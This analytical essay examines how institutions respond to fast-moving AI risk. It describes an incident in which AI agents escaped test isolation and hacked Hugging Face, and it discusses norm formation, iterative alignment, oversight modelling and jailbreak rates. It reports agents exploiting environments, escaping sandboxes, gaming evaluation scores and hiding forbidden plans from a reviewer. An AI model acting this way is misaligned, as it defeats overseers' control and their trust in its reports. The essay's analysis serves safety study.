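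These small failures closely resembled the large one, with the same package store, the same unauthorised messages and similar routes to the internet. OpenAI could also have responded without waiting for a law or another company. Yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Even a very accurate warning is useless unless it reaches somebody with the authority to stop the work. Meanwhile, training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the company was reinforcing behaviour that some of its staff had already noticed.

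The incident is mixed evidence about iterative deployment. The model that drove the attack was for internal use only, so the public had no chance to learn from an earlier release of it. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote on X that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. But OpenAI had already developed useful safeguards through deploying its public products, and had not applied them to its own tests. When it later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

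### Five months of responses

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Governments moved later. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

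The table counts days from 11 July. The fourth column shows how much AI time horizons would grow during each delay if they doubled every four months.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days | Growth | Effect by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation | 8 | 1.05× | Changed practice |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause, stronger isolation and wider monitoring | 38 | 1.2× | Changed practice |
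| September | Amodei's essay calls for slower capability gains | 52–81 | 1.3–1.6× | One commitment and two proposals |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI pauses training again | 76–77 | 1.5× | Changed practice |
| October | METR's evaluators start work inside Anthropic | 82–112 | 1.6–1.9× | Changed practice |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 | 2.1× | Legal action without a ruling |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run | 142 | 2.2× | Changed practice |
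| 4 December | News of planned EU investigations | 146 | 2.3× | Intent |

OpenAI took concrete measures in August. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and on 26 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of one of the most severe alerts. The break-in was only part of the reason for these measures. On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

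Amodei argued for slowing down because of the incident and because AI had started to speed up its own development. The essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but its proposals for coordination among companies and governments depended on others. Anthropic's delayed training run is harder to attribute to the accident. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to a specific security incident.

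By September, OpenAI had become much better at noticing an escape, but it still could not reliably prevent one or stop it quickly. Another of its models escaped its isolated environment around 19 September, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made since July had proved insufficient. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI had taken weeks to recognise the earlier problem. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

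Political leaders drew different lessons. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. President Trump agreed with China's president in September to share information on AI dangers, then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon (2026) reported those remarks in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and also reported that OpenAI expected to have to pause again. The reporting rules in European law may not cover the internal model that did most of the work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

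Models kept improving in the meantime. Less than eight weeks after the break-in, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". By late November a version of Astra was public and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. These advances don't measure the ability to break out of a test, but they make it unlikely that the danger stayed at its July level.

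Amodei warned in his September essay that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The earliest date in that forecast is March 2027. An EU investigation that opened in December would have about three months to produce results before then, and the pending American bills would take effect later still. The forecast could easily be wrong, but if it is right, the companies' own measures are the only ones in the table that came early enough to matter.

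In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." Helen Toner took some encouragement from OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Market pressure makes such pacing hard to sustain. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

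### How aviation learned from crashes

Commercial aviation is perhaps the best example of a field that learned from repeated accidents, though it did not always learn from the first one. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline withdrew its Comets, and engineers modified them to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody had explained the crash. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure to imitate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. OpenAI's return to testing in July was similar, since its staff repaired the package store before they understood what the agents had been doing with it.

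Aviation had time to use such findings because aircraft designs change slowly. Metal fatigue affected later pressurised airliners as it had affected the Comet. A major American crash investigation typically takes one to two years, but airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so the findings are still useful. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. An equally long investigation of an AI incident could still explain why training rewards produce cheating, but its advice about a particular model would come too late.

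Air accident investigators also do not depend on an airline's goodwill. An international convention of 1944 requires countries to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena evidence, is independent of the aviation regulator and publishes its own findings on the cause. METR, by contrast, had six days on site under terms set by the company it was investigating. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted NTSB-level access, compelled by law after sufficiently severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which it says could take weeks or months. That would be fast by aviation's standards,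 but AI investigations would need to be fast because the technology keeps changing.

Most aviation failures are small. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses, and it now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts can use these reports to find dangerous patterns before anyone is killed. AI companies have started to disclose comparable near misses. Anthropic and Meta both reported after July that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Even the worst plane crash leaves other aircraft, the regulator and the investigators intact, but a serious loss of control over an AI system might damage the computer networks that people would need to respond.

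Even with these advantages, aviation can respond too slowly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the American regulator warned pilots about the flight-control problem but let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed 132 days later, and the two accidents killed 346 people. By comparison, California took 128 days after the Hugging Face break-in just to file its lawsuit.

### The larger shock from withholding

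The best defence of iterative deployment is that withholding models may be worse. If a developer keeps training models but stops releasing them, their capabilities grow out of public view and later arrive in one large jump. Teachers, legislators and hospital security staff would face that jump with no experience of the steps in between. Withholding models also gives a developer no control over its rivals. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year in hacking, and OpenAI expects many outside models to match its agents' abilities soon.

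The early release of ChatGPT also exposed a serious flaw in the EU's draft AI Act in time for lawmakers to correct it. If OpenAI had kept the model private for two more years, the EU might have passed the law with the flaw still in it and then faced a much stronger chatbot.

This is a strong argument against withholding models while training continues. It is a much weaker argument against slowing training, because less capability then accumulates. A developer that trains nothing for six months has no larger model to release at the end, although its competitors might. The argument also allows a developer to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model from the public is most dangerous when the developer uses it to build its successor, because outsiders learn nothing from the intermediate steps and the developer reaches the next one sooner.

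## Forming norms in schools, science and public life

British road deaths fell partly because drivers and their friends came to see drink-driving as shameful. Some arguments about AI rely on a similar change in attitudes. They assume that people will learn when a student may use a chatbot, what a scientist must disclose and whom to blame for an AI agent's mistake, and that most will then behave well without supervision.

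### How a norm forms

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for people or organisations in a given role. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how such standards spread in three stages:

- Emergence: a few committed people try to persuade others. For example, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral.
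- Cascade: once enough important actors have accepted the norm, others imitate them, partly to conform and partly to look respectable.
- Internalisation: people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Among states, a cascade rarely starts before about a third have accepted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The norm against land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, about five years after the main international campaign began, and a treaty followed in December. Finnemore and Sikkink caution that many new norms never reach a cascade and that nobody can predict when one will start. Their evidence is about states, but they note that legal scholars found the same pattern within countries.

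They also quote the political scientist James Fearon's general form for a norm: "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C." People can settle on such a rule only if they encounter X repeatedly, recognise it as the same act and see how others react. A land mine in 1997 was much like one in 1992, but a teacher whose students used AI to correct grammar one year and to write whole essays the next has encountered two different acts.

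A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a community needs θ years of experience with one kind of act to form a norm about it. Changes in technology arrive at random, L years apart on average, and each one makes people start again. The average wait for a norm is then

L × (e^(θ/L) − 1)

With θ = 2 years:

| Average time between changes | Average wait for a norm |
|---|---|
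| 10 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 6.4 years |
| 6 months | 27 years |

In the last case, the norm takes a generation to form and goes out of date six months later, on average. The assumption that people start again from nothing is too pessimistic, because some of what they learned may still apply. How much still applies depends on what the norm is about.

### Tools and duties

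A rule against using ChatGPT in essays covers only one company's product. *Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of 91 university AI policies, most of them American, mentioned ChatGPT by name, and it questions how well these policies will age as students turn to other models. By contrast, a rule that students must be able to defend every claim they submit applies to any model, and to help from another person. The norm against impersonating someone without consent has lasted through letters, telephones and video because it doesn't depend on the technology either. The EU's ban on nudification apps also depends on consent.

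But general duties can be too vague. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) cites a review of 142 university policies, in which Perkins and Roe found that existing language on academic integrity rarely addressed generative AI. They recommended naming the technology explicitly. A student who reads that it is wrong to submit another person's work may reasonably wonder whether that includes a machine's work. A university can keep the duty fixed and update a list of examples under it.

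Duties can also stop working if the relationship behind them changes. Holding a scientist responsible for a paper makes sense while the scientist can check it. If an AI agent runs a thousand analyses overnight, the scientist can still sign the paper, but the signature no longer shows that anyone understood the work.

### Schools and universities

Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) argue in *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* that the usual way of reforming science teaching assumes a stable tool. Researchers would develop a method, such as having students discuss conceptual questions in class, then test it and help other teachers adopt it. The method stayed the same as it spread, so the evidence still applied. But generative AI reached classrooms untested, because students simply started using it.

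Calculators also came from outside education, but new kinds arrived about ten years apart, which gave schools time to adjust. An AI tool that a teacher introduces in the first week of a semester may behave differently by week 14. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein distinguish two problems: there is little evidence about how to teach well with AI, and whatever researchers find may be obsolete before they publish it. Waiting for better evidence would solve only the first problem, and students would keep using AI in the meantime.

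They recommend that universities organise reform around approaches such as teaching students to check and refine what a model produces, and revise course rules together with students. They would rather fund teachers' time than buy specialised platforms, and would hire advisers mainly for their knowledge of teaching. They rely mostly on earlier research about reform, but also describe six one-hour workshops in their own physics department at the University of Colorado Boulder, where 19 teachers attended at least one. The workshops show that a department can work this way for one semester, but not that it can keep up for years.

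Some schools have rewritten their rules quickly. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May. Systematic data on revisions are scarce, and in June 2025 *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* still listed tracking such rules over time as future research. Most studies cover a single point in time. A study cited in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) found that 27 of 57 universities prohibited AI unless the instructor allowed it. Díaz and colleagues found total prohibition in 14 of 91 policies. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, found prohibition by default in only 4 of 55 documents. The samples and definitions differ too much for these declining shares to establish a trend away from bans. For instance, about ten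 of Ansari's documents were publishers' or editors' policies for authors.

Ansari also recorded a "volatility note" in 32 of the 55 documents, apparently a warning that the rules may change. If so, most of these institutions expect to revise their rules again. Institutions also show signs of agreement. Of the 23 documents that took a position on AI detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them. Many universities are moving towards two kinds of assessment, one supervised and one in which students may use AI. That division should last longer than rules about particular software, because a supervised exam tests what a student can do alone, however good the models become.

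Disclosure has been less successful. Institutions value it, but the limited evidence suggests that many students skip the declarations they are supposed to complete. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, students have not internalised a norm that administrators have accepted.

### arXiv's two-paper limit

Scientists do not seem to disclose AI use reliably either. HKUST Library describes a 2025 report that found signs of AI use in up to 22% of the computer science papers studied. A manual check of 200 of those papers found that only 1% disclosed it.

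Rules in science have had to change quickly. The server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, made four changes in less than a year (Gault, 2026). In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced year-long suspensions for authors who submit AI output without checking it, and in October it set a monthly limit on submissions.

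Authors may use AI but must check what it writes, and the suspension rule enforces that duty. According to CERN Courier (2026), evidence of a violation includes references to papers that do not exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Better models will leave fewer of these traces, even if authors check no more carefully. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) also reported doubts that arXiv could enforce the rule on a large scale.

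arXiv's October limit allows each person to submit two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at any time. It doesn't depend on recognising AI text. Rejected papers count towards the two, as 闻乐 (2026) explains, so submitters have a reason to send only their best work. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit and gave the September figures below. The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

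| Month | Submissions | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% a year |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% a year |
| October 2026, with the limit | 42,152 | 4.4% in one month |

The first month under the limit set a record, but October is often busier than September. In 2024 arXiv received about 24,000 submissions in October, roughly a sixth more than in September. The limit may therefore have held some papers back in 2026, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

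A limit per person controls only one of two factors:

submissions = number of submitters × average papers per submitter

With a maximum of two papers each, October's total needed at least 21,076 submitters. For example, if 28,500 people each submit one paper in a month and another 1,500 each submit five, the limit cuts the total from 36,000 to 31,500. If the number of submitters then grows by 40% a year, the total returns to 36,000 in less than five months. The limit caps the number of papers per person, which Boboris says has risen sharply. As in Naito's model of review load, this slows overall growth, but new submitters can still push the total up indefinitely.

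Existing researchers can also become new submitters, because the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not all its authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five colleagues could send ten papers a month between them. The endorsement rule addresses the number of submitters more directly, but it does nothing about people who already have accounts.

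Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the limit mainly stops those authors, moderators could have less work even as total submissions rise. September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, and a fall in that number would be better evidence of relief than a fall in submissions.

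Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for authors with advanced AI tools. SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, had already paused most submissions about AI. Its director, Cohen (2026), says it turned them away for about three months from November 2025, which eased the pressure on moderators while a committee wrote a policy. The policy came out in March 2026. A pause like this gives people time to agree on a norm, but it works only if they can apply the norm to later submissions.

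### Attitudes and habits

Pew Research Center surveys suggest that Americans' general attitude to AI settled while their habits kept changing. Pew has regularly asked adults whether they feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and has also asked whether they have ever used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
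| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Concern about AI jumped once, around the time ChatGPT became famous, and then barely changed for two years while use of AI almost doubled. Use rose even faster among British undergraduates. Surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, found that the share using AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. A university that wrote its rules when about half of its students used AI soon had to apply them to nearly all of its students.

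The steady level of concern is hard to interpret because people may have been answering about different things. In 2023 most people who heard "AI" probably thought of a chatbot that answered questions, while by 2025 some would have thought of agents that could carry out tasks. General concern is also a poor measure of norms, because two equally worried people may disagree about whether a student should be allowed to use AI to plan an essay.

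In a 2026 survey of 386 experts, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* found that 45% expected people to be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient once AI is much more advanced. 56% thought AI would by then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey ran only once, so it cannot show whether expert opinion is changing.

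### When getting used to it is the harm

People can also stop objecting because they have lowered their expectations. The lag equation describes this too. If the quality of a service falls by r points a year and expectations take τ years to adjust, the gap between what people expect and what they get settles at r × τ. Suppose a school's teaching gets worse by 5 points a year and parents' expectations adjust in one year. The teaching will always fall about 5 points short of what parents expect, so a yearly satisfaction survey will look stable. After ten years the teaching is 50 points worse. Bernardi and colleagues defined adaptation as a reduction in harm, so this would not count as adaptation, although it could easily be mistaken for it.

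Loss of skill can be just as hard to see. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students. Those with unguided access to AI did much better on maths practice problems but worse on an exam taken without it in the same session. A school that looked only at the practice work would have concluded that the students were learning more.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls it "capability masking" when managers see plausible output from AI, conclude that it has replaced human skill and hire fewer junior staff. The firm saves money immediately, but years later it has too few experienced people to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The paper offers no new data and draws mainly on studies of software development. In one, a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. The slowdown is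 probably out of date, since the tools have improved greatly, but the trial shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and states have less reason to look after them, and formal controls such as voting may weaken too. Losses in one area then spread to others, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape the law. Humans could permanently lose influence without any sudden AI takeover. Each step could look like successful adaptation, because a firm that hands a decision to a better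 AI system usually gets a better decision.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied on the forum LessWrong that this outcome seems implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI systems to look after their interests, including by warning them before they lost power. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar objection to a related scenario in 2021. Kulveit answered sceptics in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, observing that experts on one part of society tend to assume that another part will solve the problem. For instance, economists may expect the state to redistribute wealth without asking why the state would still answer to citizens.

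Greenblatt's reply weakens the claim that disempowerment is the natural result of capable AI, but people do not always have the power to act on good advice. An employee's AI system might correctly warn that delegating every decision will harm workers as a group, and also that the employee will lose their job if they refuse to delegate. Much depends on whether rights such as property and the vote remain effective when nobody needs the cooperation of the people who hold them. Pensioners keep considerable political influence after they stop working, which offers some reassurance. But their countries still depend on other people's labour, so their experience may not carry over.

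### Telling adaptation from habituation

People stop arguing publicly about a change both when they have internalised a norm and when they have merely got used to the change, so an absence of complaints doesn't show which has happened. A better test is whether people could still choose differently without too much hardship.

A school can check this by having students do some work without AI every year and comparing the results with those from before it adopted the tools. A drop is not always bad. Few people regret that engineers can no longer use a slide rule, and a society can let most people lose a skill if enough others can still practise it, teach it and check the machines. The school should therefore decide which skills to protect before scores fall, because afterwards it will be tempted to decide that the lost skills never mattered.

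How hard it is to refuse also matters. If 95% of patients accept an AI system's diagnosis and the rest can see a doctor within a week, the high figure probably reflects a real preference. If the alternative is a six-month wait, the figure says little about what patients prefer. For officials who approve an AI system's recommendations, the equivalent question is whether they still catch mistakes. If they reject fewer recommendations, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading. An agency can find out by planting a few known errors in the files and counting how many the officials notice. It can repeat the test with each new model, as long as the planted errors remain about as hard to spot.

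## Aligning each model with lessons from the last one

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many researchers hope to achieve it one generation of models at a time. In this plan, flaws show up in models too weak to do much damage, researchers learn to fix them, and the fixes carry over to stronger models. Aligned models then help to align their successors. Unlike a one-shock argument, this plan allows for capability that keeps rising, because researchers expect their response to get stronger too.

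### A chain of models

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* made a well-known case for gradual AI progress. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Weaker AI would transform the economy sooner, so this would not feel slow. But if he was right, researchers will be able to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones before the dangerous ones exist.

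Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a procedure of this kind before criticising it. It draws on plans by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. The current model, Agent N, works with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, and it then helps to assess Agent N+2. Humans hand over more of the research each time.

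Like learning from early releases, aligning each model with lessons from the last one works only if weaker models show recognisable versions of later models' flaws, researchers finish each round of work before the next model arrives, and people can recover from mistakes. The first model must also not be scheming, and a fix for one model must work on the next or at least lead researchers to one that does.

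Developers already reason this way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience can also increase concern. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

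Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this, because researchers could not have learned how hundreds of agents might conspire by studying any model from 2023. But by the same reasoning, studying today's models may not help researchers find the flaws in the models of 2029.

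Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

### Slow progress and the same endpoint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think even gradual AI progress would very likely end in catastrophe. They explain why in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict where AI development will end up rather than how it will get there. AI might become dangerous within six months, or the field might wait six years for an insight that takes another six to mature. In both cases, they argue, AI keeps improving, and humans cannot improve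 themselves fast enough to keep up indefinitely. AI systems therefore gain more and more power, until some group of them could take the planet's resources. After that, people do well only if some part of that group cares deeply about them.

The argument is strong against anyone who relies on slow progress alone, since capability that keeps rising will eventually pass any fixed limit. But iterative alignment is an attempt to build systems that do care about people, so the argument needs two more premises to defeat it:

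- Fixes fail to carry over, so the systems at the endpoint do not care about people even if their predecessors did.
- AI help cannot scale oversight, so humans with aligned AI assistants fall behind just as unaided humans would.

The book defends the first premise by arguing that training tends to produce goals developers did not intend. It also argues that an alignment method gets its decisive test only when an AI becomes strong enough to escape control, and that nobody can repeat the test if the method fails.

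Even if both premises are plausible, the path can still affect the endpoint. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to align a superintelligent system. They will be ready if it arrives in twelve years, but not if it arrives in two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes roughly this position for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He does not think researchers are a year or two away from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

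### Oversight research against capability research

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model a race between capability, A, and oversight, S, which covers alignment, control and monitoring. AI systems do the research, so the effective workforce, kA, grows as capability rises. A fixed share θ of it works on oversight:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × ((1−θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^λ_S

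The exponents λ and λ_S measure how much research speeds up when the workforce grows. β and β_S measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c and c_S are constants. The net return is ε = λ − β for capability research and ε_S = λ_S − β_S for oversight research. If ε is positive, capability accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. That date marks where the model breaks down and is not a forecast.

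As that date approaches, the ratio of oversight to capability, S/A, behaves in one of three ways:

| Net returns | Long-run ratio of oversight to capability |
|---|---|
| ε_S less than ε | Falls to zero |
| ε_S equal to ε | Settles at a level that depends on the share θ |
| ε_S greater than ε | Grows without limit |

The share θ determines which of these happens only if the two returns are exactly equal. A larger share multiplies the speed of oversight research by a constant, whereas a difference in returns compounds with every gain in capability. The share does change the timing, and compared with spending nothing on oversight, it multiplies the time until the model breaks down by (1−θ)^(−λ). If λ is 1.4, a share of 20% makes that period 37% longer.

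A worked example shows how much a fixed share can still achieve. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for illustration, so ε = 0.39. Suppose that oversight research has λ_S = 1.2 and β_S = 1, so ε_S = 0.2. Late in the race,

S/A is proportional to A^((ε_S − ε)/β_S) = A^(−0.19)

Every tenfold gain in capability then cuts the ratio by about 35%. Doubling the oversight share from 10% to 20% makes the ratio 2.7 times higher at any given level of capability. After capability grows about another 190-fold, the ratio falls to where the smaller share would have put it at the start. If people use that time to improve the returns to oversight research, the extra spending could decide the outcome.

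Slowing capability does not guarantee that oversight keeps pace either. In another example from the paper, developers move more and more of the workforce to oversight, just fast enough that capability grows exponentially and never reaches infinity. But the difficulty of finding new ideas for oversight rises very quickly. If capability and oversight both start at 1, then by the time capability has grown 22,000-fold, 99% of the workforce is doing oversight research and the ratio of oversight to capability is below 0.01.

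The model leaves out computing power and data, and assumes that returns never change. It also treats oversight as a single quantity, although people might be good at monitoring a system whose goals they cannot control. Li and colleagues caution that S/A is only assumed, not proven, to indicate whether oversight is adequate. A checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks, so a falling ratio could be safe for a long time. They also stress that their result does not show that fixed safety spending is useless, because such spending can change how much time people have to intervene. They recommend measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget. Without those measurements, the model cannot show whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people must eventually fall behind.

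### Whether fixes carry over

Few studies have tracked how alignment changes from one generation of models to the next. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested models on 37 kinds of behaviour, lists such tracking as future work. Across models, scores on 36 of the behaviours tended to rise and fall together, but self-preservation scores tended to fall as the others rose, which is a reason not to assume that progress in one area spreads to the rest.

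Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared successive generations of models in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, meant to draw out illegal, unethical or false content. The team gave the same prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated how harmful the answers were. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, as a range across prompts with and without images.

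| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4–7% | 26–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | Under 3% | 19–20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 63–72% | 50–60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 32–36% | 34–35% |

The size of these changes is uncertain. Ford and colleagues' summary gives rises of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and a small improvement for Qwen, but none of these figures matches the rates they report for each model. Both sets of figures show the GPT and Claude models getting worse overall and the Pixtral models getting better. The GPT and Claude models may have done worse partly because the newer ones refused fewer requests outright. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, even if its judgement were no better. The results are still evidence against the idea that each generation automatically keeps the safety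 of the last one.

A fix can also fail within a single model's training. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between a model's general training on text and its later fine-tuning, to teach it good motives that should guide it in unfamiliar situations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that this helped in favourable conditions. But small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned, and the benefits spread inconsistently to behaviour not demonstrated in training. The experiments used one fairly simple setting and three model families, and frontier developers may have better methods. Even so, every new model goes through new training, so developers need fixes that still work afterwards.

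### AI systems as alignment researchers

The evidence is more encouraging for flaws that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five AI agents to ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. It then received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. The rules barred agents from training on test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour. For every failure, the top method also did well on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

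The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so agents can try far more ideas for the same money.

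Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment much closer to the plan in which Agent N aligns Agent N+1. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. This is good evidence that a model can help to align a slightly stronger one. However, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

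They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability. Agents can test hundreds of ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days. In Li and colleagues' model, such delays could lower the returns to oversight research. Agents also have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has discovered.

A monitor found that the AI agents doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score, but eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that a model that pursues high scores more strongly might hide its cheating better.

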